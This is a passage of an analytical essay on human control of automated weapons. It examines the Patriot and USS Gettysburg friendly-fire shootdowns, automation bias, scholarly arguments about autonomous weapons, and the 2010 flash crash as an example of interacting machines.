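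It is still uncertain whether the batteries misidentified White's jet or responded to a false track. Central Command concluded that they had misidentified the jet, and in 2007 Hawley also wrote that Patriot had misclassified it as a ballistic missile. By 2017 he believed that the track was false and the jet happened to be nearby. Both accounts may be partly right, because the radars could have produced the false track while following White's jet.

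Pilots already knew that Patriots were a danger to them. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that he believed had targeted him. The missile hit the radar, but nobody was hurt.

### Eighteen per cent or one in 500,000

Patriots engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. With the two friendly aircraft, that makes 11 engagements, of which 18 per cent were fratricides. Eleven is a small number, and if the engagements are treated as independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 52 per cent. (*Machine Failing*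 gives 25 per cent by counting the F-16 incident as a third case in 12 engagements, but that time the Patriot was the victim.)

The Board also looked at how many chances Patriot had to make a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 batteries, so it put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". Each was an exposure, meaning an occasion on which a weapon could attack the wrong target. The expected number of wrong attacks is the number of exposures multiplied by the error rate. With a million exposures and an error rate of 1 in 10,000:

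1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 wrong attacks

A system that made the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time would therefore have attacked about 100 friendly aircraft. Patriot attacked two, a record that looks very good or very bad depending on the denominator used to calculate the error rate.

| Two wrong attacks out of | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18 per cent, or about 1 in 6 |
| 41,000 sorties | About 1 in 20,000 |
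| 1 million exposures (assumed) | 1 in 500,000 |

The bottom row makes Patriot look more reliable than it was. Even if every battery had observed every sortie once, there would have been only about 2.5 million observations, and most of those would have been easy cases, because an aircraft cruising with a working IFF hardly resembles a missile. The hard cases were aircraft with a silent IFF descending towards a battery. Nobody has published a count of those, but Patriot's error rate among them must have been far higher than 1 in 500,000.

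The 18 per cent is also partly an accident of the war, because Iraq fired so few missiles. Let F be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that one of them draws a wrong attack, and M the number of enemy missiles, all of which the system engages. The share of engagements that are fratricides is

fF / (fF + M)

In Iraq, fF was 2 and M was 9, so the fratricide share was 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Against 900 missiles, the same system with the same error rate would have had a fratricide share of 0.2 per cent, while killing as many friendly airmen. To reduce the share to 1 per cent against nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, about 1/22 of its actual rate.

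Pilots care most about the risk per sortie, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how likely the symbol is to be wrong. By that measure, the 2003 record was worse than 18 per cent suggests. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, and the only target that an American Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado.

None of these rates shows whether people would have done better without the automation. Friendly fire also happens with weapons other than Patriot. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that an American pilot had to eject in December 2026 after another American aircraft targeted his.

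### Automation bias

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain what he saw as the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the accident boards' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They diagnosed automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without checking it.

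Hawley traced the problem to decisions made decades earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was meant for use in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk, but Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Early studies found Patriot's automatic mode too unreliable against aircraft, and when the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

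In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to handle each step of an interception. The Army was delighted with the results, but Congress's auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone.

Over the following years, operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the operators' training did not cover this. Crews practised rote drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Army also shortened their training and put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. Hawley therefore placed little blame on the operators, who had mostly done what the Army taught them.

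His research was a case study with no comparison group, so it cannot show how often a better-trained crew would have held fire. The British inquiry supports him on the Tornado, since it also found that crews learned to trust the system and got little practice in spotting false alarms. But "without checking" is a little unfair to a crew whose IFF check seemed to confirm the threat and who had little else to consult.

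Automation bias explains less about the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director wrongly believed there was a missile, but he never approved a recommendation to fire. He fired by mistake because he misunderstood what his order would do.

Hawley argued more broadly that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, however conscientious they are. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argued that if the crew is also poorly trained, the system is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode. On this view, the Patriot crew's approval of the attack on the Tornado was a much weaker safeguard than the word "semi-autonomous" suggests.

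### Neglect or normal accident?

Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents, and Hawley also uses Perrow's term for such incidents. The F/A-18 shootdown fits the definition much better than the Tornado one does.

The Tornado shootdown had many interacting causes, as Perrow's theory would predict. Nobody planning a shipment of radios would expect it to matter to a British navigator with a faulty power supply. But the central sequence was short. The aircraft's IFF failed, the aircraft descended towards a Patriot battery, the computer classified it as a missile, and the battery's crew shot it down. Apart from the IFF, the equipment worked as designed, so anyone who had asked how Patriot would treat an aircraft on that path with no IFF signal could have predicted the result.

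The Defense Science Board wrote that the IFF's poor performance was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it, and said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. The Board was discussing IFF generally, and the Tornado probably had a power fault of its own. But that does not excuse the planners, who only needed to know that IFF sometimes fails to respond.

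The warnings about Patriot kept recurring and concerned the same confusion that killed the Tornado's crew, so missing them is harder to excuse than missing the warning before Three Mile Island, which Perrow excused as one of thousands. The shootdown was mostly a component-failure accident that the Army had neglected to prevent.

In the F/A-18's case, interference created a false missile track, and a precaution against one kind of accident had left the batteries in automatic mode. An order to make them ready therefore caused them to fire, and the interceptor hit an aircraft that nobody had aimed at. A designer or trainer is unlikely to have foreseen that combination, and once the order went out, there were only seconds to stop the launch. The standby rule did not make Patriot more dangerous than automatic mode alone, which would have fired at the false track immediately. But it seemed to give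 commanders a manual check, without making clear to the tactical director that "ready" now meant "fire".

Some evidence counts against this reading. Central Command found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to ready. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough information to abort the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and he was probably right, given how few seconds the director had. A plain warning on the display that the launchers would fire when ready might also have prevented the accident, but Perrow's theory allows for preventable failures, provided nobody foresaw how they would combine.

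A harder objection is that Hawley had warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, which one of the accident investigators later told him had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley himself thinks only that his profession can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, not when or how often they will make them. In 1992 he could foresee that operators would misunderstand what the machine was about to do, but he could hardly have foreseen that a standby rule and a ghost track would be involved. *Machine Failing*, despite its emphasis on procurement, also finds that normal accident theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown best.

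### What changed afterwards

Scharre argued, correctly, that the operators at least prevented a mass fratricide because they could stop the system once they saw it going wrong. But it took two attempts, and the F/A-18 was shot down under the first, the standby rule. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further shootdowns largely by taking Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

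The British remedies were narrower and easier to carry out. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF could fail. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that work on these changes was under way.

In the United States, the Defense Science Board wanted the military to fix the IFF, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and give operators more control. It acknowledged that a largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there had been more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It also developed new software and a larger command post to give the people making those decisions a better picture of what was in the air.

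When the Army tested these improvements in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, according to Hawley. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. A year later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had worked on the system throughout, so his account is more credible. Like the Board, he wanted operators to have more control, but he thought they often needed deep knowledge of the system to intervene well. He wrote that Patriot crews still did not stay in the job long enough to become really good at it.

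## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and what human control can do

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed. The accident resembles the Patriot shootdowns, but here the ship's captain decided to fire, and Navy investigators concluded that there had been enough time and information to avoid the shootdown. The case is therefore a useful test of how much protection a human decision provides.

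The Truman and its escorts, a carrier strike group, were in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that had been firing drones and missiles at ships there. The Gettysburg directed the group's air defence. In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page investigation with many passages blacked out.

### How two jets became "unknown"

A cruiser has several ways to recognise a friendly jet. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both quote the investigation at length and describe problems with nearly all of these methods that night.

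| Source of information | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | It had failed on and off for weeks, and the crew on duty did not know |
| Link 16, a data link over which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions | It had worked badly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's own radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land |
| An E-2D Hawkeye, a surveillance aircraft overhead | Its radar had faults |
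| The plan for the night's flights | The Gettysburg took no part in the planning |

The crew also had little practice with the carrier's aircraft, because the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships.

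The carrier's jets attacked targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors with concerns. When the jets later headed back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

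Meanwhile, a new team was taking over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew tracks and fights enemy aircraft and missiles. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new team did not know that the IFF was faulty. The two jets appeared on its screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The team's ignorance of the fault mattered as much as the fault itself. A crew that knows its IFF is broken learns nothing from a missing reply, but a crew that thinks it is working will take the silence as a sign of an enemy. Patriot's computer had treated the Tornado's silence in the same way. (The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but its own account includes the faulty IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.)

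### Five minutes without an order

The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). At 11:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed cruise missile was now showing as friendly. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ writes that people ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire. Both accounts can be true if the callers had no authority to give the order.

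The delay did not lead to the loss of a second aircraft, because the second missile was in the air about a minute after the first. The pilot of the targeted jet accelerated, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. It is unclear whether anyone on the ship helped. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated" before impact, which may mean that somebody aborted it.

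The Gettysburg targeted a third jet but never fired at it. Press accounts of the redacted investigation do not explain why the crew held back. If they did so on their own, they realised their mistake before their superiors acted on it.

### What the investigators concluded

The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not speak up firmly enough to stop a superior's mistake. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the investigators also found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. This sounds like the automation bias that Hawley found among Patriot crews. The investigators put most of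 the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

They also found that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the accident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). If that is right, the shootdown meets only half of Perrow's definition of a normal accident. Several failures interacted in a way nobody had planned for, but trained people could have understood what was happening.

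According to the Washington Times, the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. Such clues are easier to pick out afterwards, as Perrow said of the warnings before Three Mile Island, and the investigators already knew the jets were friendly. The ship's IFF, however, had been failing for weeks, and someone only had to tell the new watch. For that reason the accident is closer to the loss of the Tornado, which was mostly the result of neglect, than to the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18.

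The shootdown also shows that coupling can depend on what people believe. A crew can take several minutes to identify a jet waiting to land, because it poses no threat, but they have very little time to identify a cruise missile. Once the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for missiles, they thought they had no time to check, which made the mistake harder to correct.

A senior Navy officer told reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the computer system that connects a warship's sensors and weapons. Another officer said the IFF problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. Over 30 American surface ships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea. Human control therefore did not remove the danger of a common-mode failure, because the captains were all relying on similar software to identify what their sensors detected.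 Human control may have limited the damage, since each captain still had to decide separately to fire. But the other ships may never have met the same combination of faults.

### The human as circuit breaker

Scharre compared the operator to a circuit breaker because approving each attack separately puts a pause between one and the next.

To see how much this could matter, imagine a weapon that fires every ten seconds and has begun to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. This is a hypothetical case and does not describe the Gettysburg. If the weapon fires unless someone stops it, and nobody does so for five minutes, it makes

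300 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 30 attacks

If the weapon needs approval for every attack, it will not attack during five minutes of silence from its operators. The advantage of requiring approval is that confusion and delay stop the weapon, whereas under supervised operation they let it continue.

The strike group's staff supervised the Gettysburg. The ship could fire without their permission, but they could overrule it, and the investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The five-minute delay is therefore evidence about supervised operation, although the staff were supervising a crewed ship rather than an autonomous weapon. It suggests that a supervisor may respond far too slowly even when someone is on the radio asking the ship to stop.

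The captain was in the position of an approver, and he approved two wrong attacks. Scharre's argument depends on how likely a person is to repeat a mistake. Let q be the probability that someone who has approved one wrong attack also approves the next. If q stays the same and neither targets nor ammunition run out, the expected number of wrong attacks, counting the first, is

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q)

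An operator who repeats the mistake half the time will make two wrong attacks on average, and one who repeats it 90 per cent of the time will make ten. To match the hypothetical weapon's 30 attacks, an operator would have to repeat the mistake about 97 per cent of the time.

New information keeps q low. A minute between shots may be long enough for someone to report that the first one hit friendly forces. Ten seconds probably isn't, and an operator approving attacks at that rate would be repeating a single judgement. Human approval therefore protects best when attacks are slow and their results quickly become known. It may be impossible when machines fight each other faster than people can follow.

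The hypothetical also exaggerates the danger on the night of the shootdown, when the Gettysburg is known to have misidentified only three jets. A cruiser that fired without a human decision might have shot at all three, and at any others still in the air. Human control seems to have spared at least one jet, if a person decided not to fire at it.

### Other mistakes by people

Another American cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down the wrong aircraft in July 1988. It destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner crossing the Persian Gulf, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending.

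The crew of the Vincennes misread equipment that was working. Technology improved over the next 36 years, but the crew of the Gettysburg still shot down a friendly aircraft after trusting faulty equipment. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the second accident "all the more puzzling" because the Gettysburg had much more advanced sensors and its target was on a predictable refuelling flight.

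In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested missiles fired from the ground. Two days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) repeated the report but could not confirm it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18.

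It is still unclear why the Kuwaiti pilot, if it was one, mistook the F-15Es for enemy aircraft. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, describes an Iranian state television interview in which three pilots said their raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate, though CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft at the time. If the press reports are right, this is the most awkward of these cases for Scharre, because one person made the same mistake three times despite the pauses between shots.

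Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because another American aircraft had targeted the jet, after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. In *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), an American official confirmed that American forces had fired on it. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether they hit the jet, whose pilot survived, and nobody has said publicly why they took it for an enemy.

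These accidents show that leaving the decision to a person does not always prevent an attack on the wrong aircraft. They are not evidence that a machine would have done better, because a list of accidents leaves out the occasions when a person correctly held fire, and the role of automated equipment in the two 2026 cases is unknown.

### Heller and the ideal soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier. This soldier sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do.

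Heller illustrates the point with a case that critics often use. A soldier meets children who are pointing realistic toy guns at him, and their mother looks frightened. Critics say a human would understand that the children are playing, whereas a machine would classify them as armed attackers. Heller changes the details. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, there is fighting all around him, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. A human could still work out that they are playing, but this soldier will quite possibly shoot.

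He backs this up with psychological research. People make almost 95 per cent of their decisions by fast, intuitive thinking, which is more prone to error than deliberate reasoning, and danger and uncertainty make such errors more likely. The Gettysburg investigators also thought that "physiological and psychological factors" might have reduced the watch team's grasp of the situation.

Heller also argues that humans, rather than the machine, decide whom to kill, because they choose in advance which kinds of people and objects it may attack, and it carries out those rules. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

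Heller is right that machines should be compared with real soldiers. But evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show that machines make fewer, and his prediction depends on future technology. He concedes that machines will struggle in some settings to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, though he thinks people are no better at it. Even a lower error rate would not by itself resolve Scharre's worry about how far one failure could spread.

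It is hard to say whether a machine would have done better than the captain. It would not have been tired or just starting a watch, and it might have given more weight to the clues that the jets were friendly. But it would have depended on the same IFF and data link. If its programmers had assumed, as the crew did, that those systems worked, it would have made the same mistake.

### The chess analogy

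Some of the early enthusiasm for combining people with machines came from chess. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, Scharre (2015) compared the idea to "centaur chess", in which a human and a computer play on the same side. Such teams were then said to play the best chess in the world. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, used the same analogy to argue that the best system would include both people and machines, because machines are better at narrow tasks but fail badly outside them, while people can adapt.

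The analogy no longer holds. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, and a person who overrules the program usually picks a worse move. If war were like chess, human control would be useful only until the machines improved.

War differs from chess in ways that favour keeping a human involved. Chess players can see the whole board, follow fixed rules and cannot disguise their pieces, whereas military software has to work from faulty sensors against enemies who are trying to fool it. The circuit-breaker argument also doesn't require the human to be better than the software. Someone who is worse at recognising aircraft can still stop the software after learning that it has shot down a friendly one. However, that person will sometimes stop correct attacks, and this drawback grows as the software improves.

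### Control before the shot

There is a further difficulty with relying on the person who approves the attack, which is that even a perfectly rational captain would often fire at friends. Suppose that losing a cruiser is 150 times as bad as losing a jet, that a cruise missile has a 10 per cent chance of sinking the ship if the crew leaves it alone, and that the ship's own missiles never miss. If p is the probability that an unknown object is a missile, firing does less expected harm than waiting when

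p × 0.1 × 150 > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is more than 1/16, or about 6 per cent. A captain who was 90 per cent sure that the object was a friendly jet would still be right to shoot it down. The numbers are invented, and the Gettysburg's investigators thought that the information available did not justify firing. But where the ship has much more to lose than the jet, careful judgement at the last moment gives the jet little protection. Its safety depends on what people did earlier to make sure that it would not appear as unknown.

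Larry Lewis made a similar argument from experience on land in a 2018 paper for CNA, an American organisation that analyses military operations. He wrote that diplomats in Geneva were treating having a human pull the trigger as a cure for the risks of autonomous weapons, although people often shoot the wrong people by mistake. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. During the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties.

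Lewis wanted human control over the whole targeting process, from planning onwards. His main evidence came from Afghanistan, where planners in the NATO-led force began in 2009 to study normal civilian life in an area before an operation, so that soldiers had fewer judgements to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. Other things were also changing in Afghanistan, so the fall does not prove that the planning was responsible, but most arguments in this debate rest on weaker evidence.

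He also warned that following the law would not be enough. An early study of self-driving cars had found them five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars. They were never at fault, because they obeyed the rules of the road, but they did not anticipate other people's bad driving. The study is weak evidence about today's cars, but the analogy is still useful because a weapon could follow every targeting rule and keep hitting things its operators wanted to spare.

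The Gettysburg shootdown supports Lewis's argument. Most of the steps that might have saved the jet should have been taken hours or weeks before the captain's decision. The Navy could have repaired the IFF or kept the cruiser with the carrier for longer, and the outgoing watch could have told the incoming one about the fault. The Navy's remedies, which included software corrections and 15 new training initiatives, also apply before a captain has to decide.

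Lewis proposed introducing autonomous weapons first in settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. He included air defence, which now looks too optimistic. The Vincennes killed 290 civilians while conducting air defence, and friendly aircraft fly in almost any war in which the United States defends its ships. A narrower setting, such as defence against objects too fast to be aircraft, would fit his principle better.

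Lewis and Scharre mostly address different parts of an accident. Planning and identification make a wrong attack less likely, while approval of each attack limits how many follow. Early controls can also fail unnoticed, as when the Navy shortened the joint exercise, leaving the person at the end of the process as the only safeguard.

### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the legal and moral blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputations of the technology and of the people who designed it and decided how to run it.

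One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island. Newspapers put "human error" in their headlines within two weeks of the accident, although managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks beforehand. Elish argued that the operators were blamed out of proportion to the control they had, not that they did nothing wrong.

This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a human to approve attacks. An army could satisfy such a rule by giving a poorly informed soldier a few seconds to press a button. The soldier would prevent few mistakes but could be blamed for the rest, so the army and its suppliers would have less reason to fix the system.

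The Gettysburg's captain had real authority over the missiles, and the investigators thought he could have understood his ship's faults and allowed for them. But they also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Other people had shortened the joint exercise and written the Aegis software.

The Navy did not blame the captain alone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he approved the investigation that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group. The captain left his post in January 2025, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has refused to say whom it punished or how. Some of the airmen the Gettysburg had fired at thought that nobody was being held accountable or doing anything to stop it from happening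 again. Accounts they had shared with squadron mates ended up on social media.

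## The 2010 stock market crash and clashes between opposing machines

The Patriot and Gettysburg crews shot at aircraft on their own side, whose equipment and flight plans they could have known in advance. Autonomous weapons will also face enemy autonomous weapons, whose programming is secret. Wars have produced little public evidence of how such weapons react to each other, so Scharre looked to the stock market, where rival firms' trading programs were already reacting to each other.

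### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it owned.

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account of the crash. Marron (2010) quotes its central passage in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*. According to this account, a firm sold contracts using a program that aimed to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the firm had used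 both people and programs, some of which took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and seldom hold much. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then started selling to reduce their holdings. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund manager's program responded only to volume, so this trading made it sell faster. Soon the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the report's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

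A simple model shows how a 9 per cent rule can feed on itself. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads other traders to trade k more contracts among themselves within a minute. In the next minute, the program will then sell an extra

0.09 × (1 + k)

contracts in response to its own earlier sale. If k is 5, that is about half a contract, and the effect dies away. If k is more than about 10, it is more than one contract, and sales grow every minute. The people who chose the 9 per cent could not have calculated this in advance, because k depended on other firms' programs.

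Scharre wrote that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports more precisely that the Dow fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, after prices had been sliding all day. The sudden fall was 5 or 6 per cent, and it took the market to 9 or 10 per cent below its opening level. Some shares fell much further, including those of Accenture, a consulting firm, which went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes.

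At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but no trades could go through until an auction set a new price. Prices then began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini had recovered nearly all its losses.

### The dispute over the cause

The Chicago exchange objected that sales like Waddell & Reed's were too small and too common to explain such a crash. The official figures partly support this objection. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next seven minutes, about twice as fast, while prices were rising. The sale was harmful only while buyers were scarce. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's finding that just before the pause, buying orders in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1 per cent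 of that morning's level.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account that traded E-minis that week. They found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings agree with the official account but do not independently support it, because the regulators had used an early version of the same study.

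In 2015 the American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market by "spoofing", or placing orders that one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his program placed four to six huge sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly any led to a sale. To other traders, this looked like heavy selling pressure. On the day of the crash, the program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the market, and it changed them more than 81,000 times.

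Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had already spent four months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, but that does not show he caused the crash. His program's orders disappeared at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, and removing sell orders should have reduced the selling pressure. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the market price as his have little or no effect on later prices, and thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash.

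They also cast doubt on whether the five-second pause ended the crash. As the crash began, published prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 became increasingly out of date. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because of the pause, the labels or both. Nobody can rerun the crash to find out, because the trading programs are secret.

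In *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, published in Nautilus, Clearfield and Weatherall thought it was a mistake to search for a culprit. They compared the market to a sandpile, in which any grain may start an avalanche once the pile is steep enough, and argued that modern markets are complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. They were right that the state of the market mattered more than the trigger. But the crash fits Perrow's definition of a normal accident only loosely, because the definition requires several failures and most of the programs worked as intended. The one obvious mistake was letting a program sell $4.1 billion of contracts at any price, and that mistake could have been foreseen.

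### Why neither side can test the whole

Each firm understood the rules of its own trading program, but no firm could test the larger system the programs formed together, because each hid its program from the others. Opposing militaries have even stronger reasons for secrecy.

Imagine two navies patrolling a disputed strait with autonomous boats. Navy A's boats answer any show of force with 1.2 times as much force of their own, by coming closer, bringing more boats or firing warning shots. Navy B's boats answer with b times the force they meet. Each full exchange therefore multiplies the level of force by

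1.2 × b

A's engineers guess that b is 0.8, which makes the product 0.96, so every incident dies down in their simulations. In fact b is 0.9, so the product is 1.08 and the level of force doubles every nine exchanges. B's engineers could truthfully call their boats restrained, because the boats always respond with less force than they meet. The two governments have about nine days before the force doubles if captains make the decisions and each exchange takes a day, but only a minute and a half if the boats respond to each other every ten seconds.

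A's engineers cannot fix this by running more simulations, because they don't know the true value of b. B cannot safely publish it either. An enemy who knows exactly what makes a boat fire can engage in what Scharre calls behavioural hacking, by provoking the boat at a convenient moment or doing whatever it likes just short of the point at which the boat fires.

### Deception by an enemy

Perrow's normal accidents happen when several failures coincide by chance, as at Three Mile Island, where nobody was trying to deceive the operators. An enemy can make failures coincide deliberately. It could jam a ship's data link and send up a decoy that looks like a missile just as the crew is changing watch. A good peacetime record is weak evidence that a system would withstand such an attack, because the same combination may never have occurred by chance. The enemy may not need to hack the system, either.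 Sarao placed orders in plain view and relied on other traders to react to them, without breaking into anyone's computer.

Deception also makes it harder for militaries to share warnings about faults, as civilian industries do. A nuclear plant operator that discovers a dangerous fault can warn other plants, but a military that circulates such a warning widely risks revealing to the enemy a weakness to exploit.

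Scharre thought people were harder to deceive than machines in one respect, because they can ignore an order that makes no sense. A soldier who receives his own base's coordinates as a target will suspect a mistake or a trick, while a weapon will reject the target only if its programmers thought of that case. Still, spoofing works on human traders as well as on programs.

### War games about machine-speed escalation

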